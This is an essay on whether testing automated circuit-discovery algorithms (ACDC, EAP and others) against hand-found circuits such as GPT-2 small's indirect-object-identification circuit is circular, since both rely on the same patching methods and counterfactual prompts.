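# Circularity in testing automated circuit discovery against hand-found circuits

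## How circuits are found by hand and how algorithms are scored against them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments in which they disturbed one component at a time and watched the output. That work is slow and hard to scale (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*), and since 2023 researchers have written algorithms to do the searching. A common way to test such an algorithm is to run it on a behaviour that people have already analysed and count how much of the published circuit it returns.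 The published circuit, which serves as the answer key, is called the reference circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) as the most studied in the language-model literature. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to finish a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. One simple way to do this is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues set out to learn whether GPT-2 small does something like this, and with which parts.

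### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token's position, called the residual stream. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next, and the logits determine the probabilities.

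An attention head has three inputs, and the hand analysis depends on telling them apart. The query, computed at the position where the head writes, determines what the head looks for. The keys, computed at earlier positions, are what the query is matched against. This matching determines where the head attends, and the values are the content it copies from there. Researchers label heads by layer and index, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

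Every component adds its output to a common stream, so the input of any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which each component has a direct edge to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 under slightly different conventions. A circuit is a small subset of these edges.

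To measure how well the model does the task, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference: the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A prompt with exactly that average difference gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The measure is useful because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends it partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer.

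### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal activation (the numbers that a component outputs on a given prompt) with its value from another prompt and measures the change in the model's output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a map of where the model handles the landmark.

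The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal components that deal with Merkel and Biden, but will miss those that respond to "political leader" or "the answer is a country", because they do the same thing on both prompts. The choice of second prompt therefore determines which components can show up. Prompts that resemble the task prompts but lack the information the task needs are called counterfactual prompts, or corrupted prompts in much of the literature.

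The direction of patching also matters. Putting a counterfactual activation into a run on the task prompt ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a task activation into a run on the counterfactual prompt ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. If two heads do the same job and either one is enough, noising just one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who uses only noising will conclude that neither matters. If the output needs both heads, denoising just one does not restore it.

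Ablation is the related practice of overwriting a signal in order to switch it off. It comes in three main kinds:

- Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt, usually a counterfactual one, which makes it the same operation as noising.

Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different information. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a signal's usual average as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes whatever varies. If every prompt has a name at a certain position, the mean preserves the information that a name belongs there, but not which name it was.

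Path patching is a form of activation patching that confines the change to chosen paths. An ordinary patch to one head changes the input of every later component, so a drop in performance might come through any of them. To patch a path, Wang and colleagues first ran the model on the task prompt and on the counterfactual prompt and stored all activations. They then reran the task prompt with the head under test, called the sender, set to its counterfactual value and every other attention head frozen at its value from the task prompt. MLPs recomputed as normal. During this run they recorded the inputs to the chosen receivers, such as the queries of certain later heads. In a last run on the task prompt, they set only those receivers to the recorded values and let everything after them recompute. The change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measured how much the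 path from sender to receiver mattered.

### The hand analysis of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from short hand-made lists. They used only single-token names, places and objects so that positions line up across prompts. They also made a version of each template with the first two names swapped, so the prompts include both BABA and ABBA name orders.

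For the counterfactual, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These ABC prompts keep the grammar but repeat no name, so no single name is the right answer. Wang and colleagues used them to get the replacement activations for path patching and the averages for mean ablation. They computed the averages separately for each template to preserve grammatical information.

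Wang and colleagues searched backward from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits at the final position. Patching three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, caused a large drop in logit difference. On IOI prompts these heads attend mostly to the indirect object (average attention 0.59). A separate check of their weights showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, with the input name among the top five outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers because they lower the logit of the name they attend to.

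Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. The values seemed only to copy and the keys probably carried little information about the task, so they patched the paths into the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. These heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and patching all four shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues therefore called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. They also separated two signals in the heads' output, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first occurs. Flipping the position signal changed the logit difference more than twice as much as flipping the name signal.

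Wang and colleagues next patched the paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads and found four heads active at the second "John". Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first "John". When A is followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head responds to a new A by attending to that B. Induction heads depend on earlier heads that pass information about each token to the next position, and patching the paths into the induction heads' keys located two of these previous-token heads. Patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads found three more heads, one duplicate-token head and two induction heads, all with attention patterns that Wang and colleagues describe as fuzzy.

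Wang and colleagues found the last class, the backup name movers, when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They repeated the first experiment in this damaged model and picked the eight strongest heads outside the other classes. They say that the cut-off, a 2% effect, was arbitrary, and that the exact choice of these eight hardly changes how the circuit behaves. But the choice does matter when the circuit is later used as an answer key, since these eight make up almost a third of its heads.

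| Class | Heads | Role | Experiment that brought it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | Paths to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to | Paths to the logits |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from the subject | Paths to name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that the subject has occurred before | Paths to S-inhibition values (0.10: keys) |
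| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route | Paths to S-inhibition values (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about a token to the next position | Paths to induction heads' keys |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Copy the name when the name movers are off | Paths to the logits after knocking out the name movers |

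The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and no MLPs, because the main experiments left MLPs intact. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of those later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, but a version with half as many heads matched the full model at least as closely, so faithfulness is weak evidence about which heads belong. Minimality requires every head to contribute something, and each one did, though some contributed as little as 1%. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. They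 did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a greedy search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that their account had gaps they could not yet interpret.

### Two algorithms that do the searching

Conmy and colleagues found a common routine in several such hand analyses, including those of circuits for comparing years ("greater-than") and completing Python documentation ("docstring"). Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out, a metric, and how finely to divide the model. Then they patch repeatedly to remove the components and connections that do not matter. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the patching.

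ACDC starts from the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing the edge's signal with its value on a counterfactual prompt. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far the pruned model's output is from the full model's. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit, and a higher τ gives a smaller one. Testing each edge takes at least one run of the model.

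*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which reduces computation by estimating all the patching effects at once. For each edge, EAP multiplies the change in the signal from the task prompt to the counterfactual prompt by the gradient of the metric with respect to that signal: score = (e_counterfactual − e_task) · ∂L/∂e. This linear approximation of patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. The approximation can be rough: on the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these scores and real patching effects (R² = 0.27).

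### Scoring against the reference

To score either algorithm, researchers check how well it classifies each edge in the model as inside or outside the reference circuit. The reference must therefore be a list of edges, but the IOI analysis had produced classes of heads with arrows between the classes. Conmy and colleagues converted these into edges. Where an arrow joined two classes, they connected every head in one to every head in the other, through the inputs that the arrow specified. They also included all connections between these heads and the MLPs, although the hand analysis had not tested those connections individually. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges.

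Different translations of a published circuit give different reference sets of edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 963 edges for the same published IOI circuit. Its docstring reference has 24 edges, compared with 37 in Conmy and colleagues, and its greater-than reference has 235, compared with 262. An algorithm's score can therefore rise or fall because of a convention that nobody has tested against the model.

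The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of reference edges that the algorithm returns. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it returns. Precision is the share of returned edges that are in the reference. Suppose an algorithm returns 1,000 edges for IOI and 500 of them are among the 1,041 reference edges. Its recall is 48%, its precision is 50%, and its false-positive rate is 500 out of 31,882, or 1.6%. The false-positive rate is this low only because the model has so many edges outside the reference. Half of the returned edges are still wrong according to the reference.

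An algorithm's threshold (τ for ACDC, k for EAP) trades these quantities off, so a single setting could make the algorithm look better or worse than it is. Researchers therefore run it at many settings, plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, and report the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means that some setting perfectly separates the reference edges from the rest, and guessing would score 0.5. The same method can be applied to heads instead of edges.

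The score is based on the intuition, which Hanna and colleagues describe and then question, that a method has found the correct circuit if its circuit overlaps heavily with a known one. Every mismatch therefore counts as the algorithm's error, even if the reference circuit is wrong. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged this problem, putting "ground-truth" in quotation marks and warning that the published circuits probably include edges that do not belong and lack some that do.

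### Strict circularity and shared assumptions

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching on prompts built from chosen templates, with the ABC prompts as the counterfactual. ACDC and EAP also use patching or an estimate of it, often on the same kind of prompt. If patching on these prompts misses a component that matters, or picks out one that doesn't, the hand analysis and the algorithm can both make that mistake, and the algorithm will be scored as correct. High agreement may therefore come more from the shared method than from either one having identified the mechanism correctly.

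Critics sometimes call this circular, a word that covers two different faults. An argument is strictly circular when its conclusion is among its premises, as it would be if someone defined the IOI circuit as whatever patching with ABC prompts returns and then cited the overlap as proof that patching finds the IOI circuit. Tests of ACDC and EAP are not circular in this sense, because an algorithm can score badly against a reference, and some do.

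The other fault, shared error, is milder and harder to detect. The reference circuit and the automated method can make the same mistake because they rest on the same assumption, for instance that the ABC prompts remove everything the task needs and nothing else. Agreement between them is evidence against mistakes that only one of them makes, but it cannot expose a shared one. Exposing a shared mistake takes an independent check, which drops at least one assumption that both rely on, such as the choice of prompts or the kind of ablation.

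## The view that recovering a published circuit is good evidence

Researchers who score algorithms against published circuits have a case for thinking a shared error unlikely. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges, so an algorithm could return a huge number of different small subgraphs. The people who found the IOI circuit used a long chain of experiments, some of which involved no patching. If a simple pruning program arrives at the same few components, the natural explanation is that those components perform the task.

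### What ACDC recovered

The main result of Conmy and colleagues is on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with two digits higher than 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,923 edges. All 68 belong to the reference circuit, and together they cover all five types of component in the hand analysis.

Luck cannot explain why all 68 edges are in the reference. The reference has 262 edges, less than 1% of the graph's edges, so 68 edges drawn at random would include 68 × 262 / 32,923 ≈ 0.5 reference edges on average. The chance that all 68 would be in the reference is below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰.

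On the IOI task, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit. Nine heads drawn at random from the model's 144 would include one or two of the 26 on average, and all nine would be in the circuit about once in 18 million draws. Conmy and colleagues add that the nine heads ACDC kept are enough to do the task.

Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat. Each describes one of many settings of the threshold τ that Conmy and colleagues tried. That matters little, because if they had reported the best of a hundred settings, the IOI odds would still be about 1 in 180,000. The greater-than figure overstates the evidence more, because edges are not independent guesses. The reference circuit connects whole groups of components to each other, so an algorithm that finds a few of the right components will also get many of the edges between them right.

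ACDC's precision was perfect, but it recovered only 26% of the greater-than edges and 35% of the IOI heads. At a much lower IOI threshold, it kept 443 edges and picked up the negative name movers it had missed, but it also included heads that the hand analysis had not found, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The greater-than run used a variant of ACDC that optimises the task's own score (the probability of correct years minus that of incorrect ones) instead of the KL divergence. Across all thresholds, this variant had an AUC of 0.461, worse than guessing, while the standard version reached 0.853. The 68 edges therefore come from one setting where the variant did very well, although it did badly overall.

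A defender can accept all of this and still say that the components which survive the strictest pruning are the right ones.

Another possible explanation is that ACDC favours certain parts of a transformer regardless of what the network has learned, and that hand-found circuits happen to lie there. Conmy and colleagues ran a relevant test on induction (continuing a repeated sequence) in a small two-layer model. They shuffled parts of the trained weights, which destroys the behaviour but leaves the typical size of the activations about the same. Two older methods, including subnetwork probing (which learns by gradient descent which components to keep), could still sometimes find a subgraph of the shuffled network that imitated the trained network. ACDC did not, so its circuits seem to depend on what the network has learned.

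### What the hand analysis had besides patching

Wang and colleagues supported their circuit with evidence other than patching, which makes ACDC's agreement with it stronger evidence. They computed copy scores from the weights of the name mover heads. For each name, they multiplied the model's vector after the first MLP by the matrix that determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, then converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name, with no ablation or counterfactual prompt. They also recorded where heads attend when the model runs normally, and they ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Such text has no names, grammar or templates, so a head that still attends to the previous token, or to an earlier copy of the current one, does so in general.

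| Class | Evidence without patching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover (3 heads) | Copy score from weights | Above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover (2) | Copy score with the sign reversed | 98%, against 12% for an average head |
| Previous-token (2) | Attention on random tokens | The two highest scores of all 144 heads |
| Duplicate-token (3) | Attention on random tokens | 0.1 and 3.0 in the top three; 0.10 does not show the pattern |
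| Induction (4) | Attention on random tokens | 5.5 and 6.9 in the top five |
| S-inhibition (4) | Attention on IOI prompts | Average of 0.51 on the second mention of the subject |
| Backup name mover (8) | Attention and output on IOI prompts | Four resemble name movers, four do not |

Eleven of the 26 heads thus have support from their weights or from random text. Some of this support is strong, since two arbitrary heads would take the top two places for previous-token attention only about once in 10,000 cases. The S-inhibition heads have the least support, although they steer the choice between the two names and are among the nine heads that ACDC found. Wang and colleagues say that they do not understand what produces these heads' attention patterns. They also say that they lacked time to test whether the duplicate-token heads' weights match a token with its own earlier copy, to test whether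 those heads pass on its position, and to fully analyze the induction heads' weights.

These checks covered only heads that patching had already selected, so they could expose a head that was wrongly included but could not find one that was missed. They also show what a head does in general, without showing that the IOI task depends on it. The evidence comes closest to showing this dependence for the name movers, whose copying weights fit with where they attend on IOI prompts.

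Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the indirect object as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of an ordinary IOI prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the idea that the model detects duplicates, but it doesn't show which heads do so. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found such passages without the circuit.

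### The docstring circuit and head 1.0

If an algorithm could correct the hand-found circuit it is tested against, that would be good evidence that it does more than repeat the assumptions behind that circuit. Conmy and colleagues give a possible example from the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) had analysed this task by hand in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* and settled on eight heads. ACDC returned five of the eight, plus head 1.0, which was not among them. Conmy and colleagues note that Heimersheim and Janiak later added this head to improve the circuit's performance, and that ACDC was the first to show where it belongs.

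Heimersheim and Janiak identified head 1.0 before ACDC did. They reported that their eight heads alone, with all others resample-ablated, chose the right argument 42% of the time, and that adding head 1.0 raised this to 48%. The full model chose correctly 56% of the time, and guessing would give 17%. ACDC contributed the head's connections, which Heimersheim and Janiak had not tested. Still, scoring ACDC against the eight heads would count 1.0 as a false positive, so a mismatch is not always the algorithm's mistake.

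But Heimersheim and Janiak also say that head 1.0 seems to matter only when the model is restricted to the circuit's heads. ACDC works under a similar restriction, because every edge it deletes stays ablated while it tests the next one. So both searches may share the error of including a head that matters in a heavily ablated model but does little in the intact one.

Two of the heads that ACDC missed, 0.2 and 0.4, raise a similar problem. Heimersheim and Janiak call them essential, but their main patching experiments could not detect them because the counterfactual prompts changed the argument names and left the rest of the docstring alone. They found 0.2 by replacing the word "param" and looking at attention patterns, and identified the role of 0.4 by swapping its attention between positions. Conmy and colleagues left both heads out of the reference circuit, saying they are not relevant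 on the docstring prompts. ACDC then scored higher on docstring than on any other language task, with an AUC of 0.982. That score partly reflects leaving out two heads that patching on these prompts could not find.

The close match also doesn't mean that either circuit works well. ACDC's circuit has 34 edges and the reference has 37. When Conmy and colleagues ran each circuit with everything else ablated, the correct argument's logit averaged 1.7 below the strongest wrong argument's in ACDC's circuit and 1.6 below in the reference. In the full model, it averaged 0.48 above.

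### Recovery as a defence against reward artefacts

Khadka (2026) argues most explicitly for recovery as evidence in *MechRL*. Khadka used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, to train a single policy that deletes edges from GPT-2 small. The reward favours small circuits and penalises those whose output strays too far from the full model's. Khadka trained the policy on variants of the IOI, greater-than and docstring tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven new behaviours. Earlier work had named 44 components responsible for six of these behaviours, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them.

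Khadka worries that a policy can earn a high reward with a subgraph that imitates the model's output through a different mechanism. The published components were "found by people rather than by our reward", so Khadka concludes that recovering them shows the circuit captures the real mechanism. Two controls support this conclusion, since ablating the circuit destroyed the behaviour and random subgraphs of the same size did not reproduce it.

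The argument fairly answers the worry about the reward, because an artefact of one reward would be unlikely to match components that other researchers had found without it. It would be stronger if people had found all the reference circuits by hand. But according to Conmy and colleagues, the researchers who found the circuit for gendered pronouns (completing "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he") used ACDC, then checked attention patterns and some of the paths. The policy recovered all seven components of that circuit.

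The reference circuit for subject–verb agreement also came from an automatic search. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, ranked the heads by their path-patching effects, then went down the list and kept each head that improved the circuit's accuracy when everything else was resample-ablated. The resulting 12 heads chose the right verb form 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model and 50% for chance. Khadka's policy recovered 11 of them. These two behaviours account for 18 of the 42 recovered components. The policy also depends on patching, both in its reward and in its starting set of 3,000 edges, which Khadka chose with a refinement of EAP.

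Chance is a bigger problem here than it was for ACDC. These circuits have between 480 and 1,175 edges, and every attention head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 edges attached to it, so even 480 edges drawn at random would touch any given head more than 99% of the time. If a head counts as recovered whenever the circuit keeps one of its edges, a random circuit of this size would recover nearly every head. The 42 out of 44 would be much more informative alongside a count of the other heads in each circuit. ACDC's IOI result is persuasive because it returned only nine heads.

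A more modest defence treats hand-found circuits as a way to compare algorithms. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, notes for a course at David Bau's interpretability lab, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor and report a lower overall AUC for it than for subnetwork probing. In a signed remark, Atkinson writes that ACDC's value lies in its claim that researchers can automate circuit discovery and evaluate the algorithms against ground-truth circuits. He judges that this claim has "held up reasonably well". Imperfect reference circuits can rank algorithms correctly if their errors do not favour some algorithms over others, but reference circuits found by patching may well favour algorithms that patch in the same way.

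### What the odds leave open

The odds of 1 in 18 million compare ACDC with random guessing, but the serious alternative to a correct circuit is that ACDC and the hand analysis share an error. ACDC's IOI run used one of the original templates and took its counterfactual prompts from the ABC set. If patching with those prompts picks out the same heads whether or not they make up the mechanism, all nine of ACDC's heads would fall among the published 26 even if the circuit were wrong. The overlap is about equally probable under either explanation, so it gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

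## The view that agreement may only show shared assumptions

A shared error is a serious possibility only if the hand analysis and the algorithm share the choices that could cause one. The full argument is:

1. The researchers who found the reference circuits and the algorithms scored against them used many of the same prompts and counterfactual prompts, and the same test of importance, which is patching.
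2. These choices can hide part of a mechanism from anyone who relies on them, or make an irrelevant part look important.
3. When that happens, the reference circuit and the algorithm's circuit tend to contain the same mistake, and the scoring counts it as a success.
4. The score is the same whether the success is real or not.

If an algorithm and a hand analysis share assumptions, a high score is good evidence that the algorithm reproduces the analysis, but weak evidence that either correctly describes what the model does.

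This conclusion does not challenge Conmy and colleagues' claim that a program can do the patching that people used to do, because people's results are the right standard for testing that claim. It applies to their other use of the overlap scores, which is to judge whether a method finds the subgraph "corresponding to the underlying algorithm implemented by the neural network".

### What the tests reused

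For the IOI test, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 examples of one template from the original analysis, with ABC prompts as counterfactuals. For docstring, they used the prompts from Heimersheim and Janiak's published notebook and one of its counterfactual sets, which randomises the argument names in both the function definition and the documentation. For greater-than, they randomly sampled 100 data points from the set that Hanna, Liu and Variengien built for their hand analysis.

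Some of the same people also worked on both ACDC and the hand-found circuits. Arthur Conmy, the first author of the ACDC paper, co-wrote the IOI analysis, and Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote both the ACDC paper and the docstring analysis. Conmy also thanks three of his IOI co-authors for conversations that "shaped ACDC", and one of them, Alexandre Variengien, also worked on the greater-than analysis.

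The people who found a circuit are well placed to describe it, so relying on them is not improper. It still matters, because turning the published circuits into lists of edges took judgement. The greater-than analysis connected all earlier layers to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Those connections would have made up more than half of the reference, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs as a compromise. The docstring reference consists of edges that Heimersheim and Janiak thought most important but had no software to test.

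Researchers rarely list such choices as assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would establish a cause. A larger audit of 30 papers by two human coders found a similar pattern, although some exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu examined scores such as faithfulness and completeness rather than overlap with reference circuits, but studies that measure overlap usually leave their assumptions unstated too.

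### What the tests did not reuse

Miller and colleagues compared the patching methods of seven studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. Four of the seven matter here:

| Choice | IOI by hand | Docstring by hand | Greater-than by hand | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the model | Heads | Heads | Heads and MLPs | Heads and MLPs |
| What researchers patch | Paths in the search, whole heads in the final test | Whole heads | Paths | Edges |
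| Replacement value | Mean | Value on another prompt | Value on another prompt | Value on another prompt |
| Token positions | Specific ones | Specific ones in the search, all in the final test | All | All |
| Direction | Noising | Denoising | Noising | Noising |

The IOI study and ACDC differ less in their replacement values than they appear to. The IOI study used mean ablation for its knock-outs and final test, but it located most of the heads by path patching with values from ABC prompts, which ACDC also uses.

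Heimersheim and Janiak patched each token position separately and found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at two positions in the docstring. ACDC treated each head as the same node at every position, so its output could not separate the two jobs.

The metrics also differed, with the hand analyses using task-specific scores such as logit difference and ACDC using the KL divergence by default. Conmy and colleagues see ACDC's recovery of circuits people had found with other metrics as a point in favour of the KL divergence.

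ACDC did not score highest on the task where its method was most like the hand analysis. The greater-than analysis is closest to ACDC, differing only in patching paths instead of edges, and ACDC's AUC there was 0.853. The docstring analysis is the furthest from ACDC, and there the AUC was 0.982. When Conmy and colleagues switched ACDC to the logit difference that the IOI analysis had used, its AUC on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.589. The comparison is rough, because there are only three tasks and the docstring model is far smaller than GPT-2 small, but it counts against the simple version of the argument, in which every shared choice inflates the score.

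The more careful version of this view rests on two choices shared by all four methods in the table. Each method replaces signals with values from closely matched prompts, and each judges a part mainly by how changing it affects the output. These two choices are enough to produce shared errors.

### Information that never varies

An IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart differ only in their names. The signal on an edge can be written as c + v on the IOI prompt and c + v′ on the ABC prompt, where c is the part that stays the same. Resample ablation changes the signal by v′ − v, and EAP multiplies that difference by a gradient. Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues computed separately for each template, replaces v with an average and also leaves c in place. If an edge carries only c, all three methods give it an effect of zero, however much the model depends on it.

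On IOI prompts, c probably includes the fact that the next word should be a name. Some part of GPT-2 small has to compute this, and Miller and colleagues advise researchers who want to include that part to use zero ablation. If that part's output is the same on ABC prompts, neither path patching nor ACDC can find it. Its edges will be missing from both the reference and the algorithm's circuit, so they will count as correctly rejected. Adding more templates would not help, because each prompt shares its template with its counterfactual.

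Conmy and colleagues met this problem in a case where they knew the answer. They tested ACDC on two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. One reverses a list, and the other reports what share of the tokens so far are x's. The counterfactuals were shuffled inputs, in which token positions are the same as before. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position signals in the counterfactuals as well, because otherwise ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position. They could notice this because the reference came from the program's source code. With a reference found by patching on the same kind of prompts, the missing components could have been missing on both sides, and the match would have looked perfect. (Miller and colleagues later used the same two models to study the choice of ablation.)

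The docstring heads 0.2 and 0.4 are a similar case in a trained model. The main patching experiments could not detect them, and Conmy and colleagues left them out of the reference circuit.

Leaving out c is a mistake if the researchers claim that the circuit is how GPT-2 small completes the sentence, and a high overlap score will not reveal that mistake. It is not a mistake if they claim only that the circuit chooses between two names once the model is due to produce a name, because that claim does not cover whatever makes a name due.

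### Parts that can stand in for each other

Patching one part at a time misses parts that back each other up. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer to show this. Two heads each output 1, and the MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) from their outputs x and y, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is an OR gate, with a result of 1 if either head is on and 0 if both are off, so turning off only one head doesn't change the result.

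Switching off either head alone leaves the output at 1, so noising one head at a time makes both look useless. EAP also makes both look useless, because the ReLU is flat when both heads are on and the gradient is zero. ACDC does a little better because it keeps one of the two edges. Once it has permanently removed the first, removing the second changes the output.

If the reference came from testing one part at a time in the intact model, it would contain neither head. EAP would match it exactly and score higher than ACDC, whose one correctly kept edge would count as a false positive.

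*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies which searches have this blind spot. Searches based on noising find every input to an AND gate, where all the inputs are necessary, but only some or none of the inputs to an OR gate. Searches based on denoising do the reverse. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small's IOI behaviour and labelled an edge as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it. Removing one such edge barely changed the output, as expected if another edge could compensate for it. They also found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function. They warn that some edges would be mislabelled if the two searches did not return circuits of similar size.

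GPT-2 small's backup name movers are redundant in this way, but the hand analysis found them by knocking out all three name movers together. Conmy and colleagues do not list backup name movers among the classes of head in ACDC's nine-head circuit. Because the hand analysis did not share this mistake, the scoring penalises ACDC for it.

A shared error is more likely where nobody thought to knock out a whole group of components together. Wang and colleagues' completeness test suggests that such places exist, because it found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives another sign of redundancy. Its method uses gradient descent to learn a mask over all edges at once, rather than testing them one by one. Across 12 random starting points per task, the resulting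 circuits reproduced the model about equally well, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. At 60%, two circuits of equal size would each contain about one edge in four that the other lacks.

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their circuits with the hand-found ones, but cautioned that hand analyses look at "one ablation at a time without considering interactions between ablations", so the resulting circuits may not be the best ones. Like Hanna and colleagues, they prefer to judge circuits by faithfulness. Yet their method, Edge Pruning, agreed with the hand-found circuits about as well as ACDC did, with a slightly higher AUC on IOI and a slightly lower one on greater-than. Testing one part at a time therefore cannot explain most of the agreement. The use of matched counterfactual prompts might still explain it, because Edge Pruning relies on them too.

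### Tasks that people defined

Researchers made up the IOI task. Conmy and colleagues note that people usually pick a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret. GPT-2 small learned to predict many kinds of text, and it may have no mechanism whose boundaries match the task. Suppose it has a general mechanism for keeping track of who is who, and IOI prompts use only part of it. The manual and automated searches would both return that part and agree on where it ends, because they use the same prompts.

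The possibility appears in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits. Its pages name no authors, and its taxonomy is dated 16 May 2026. Its *Case Study* of the IOI circuit lists as untested whether IOI is the right description of what the circuit's 26 heads do, or a special case of working out which person a word refers to. According to the case study, nobody has checked whether removing these heads also damages related abilities such as subject–verb agreement.

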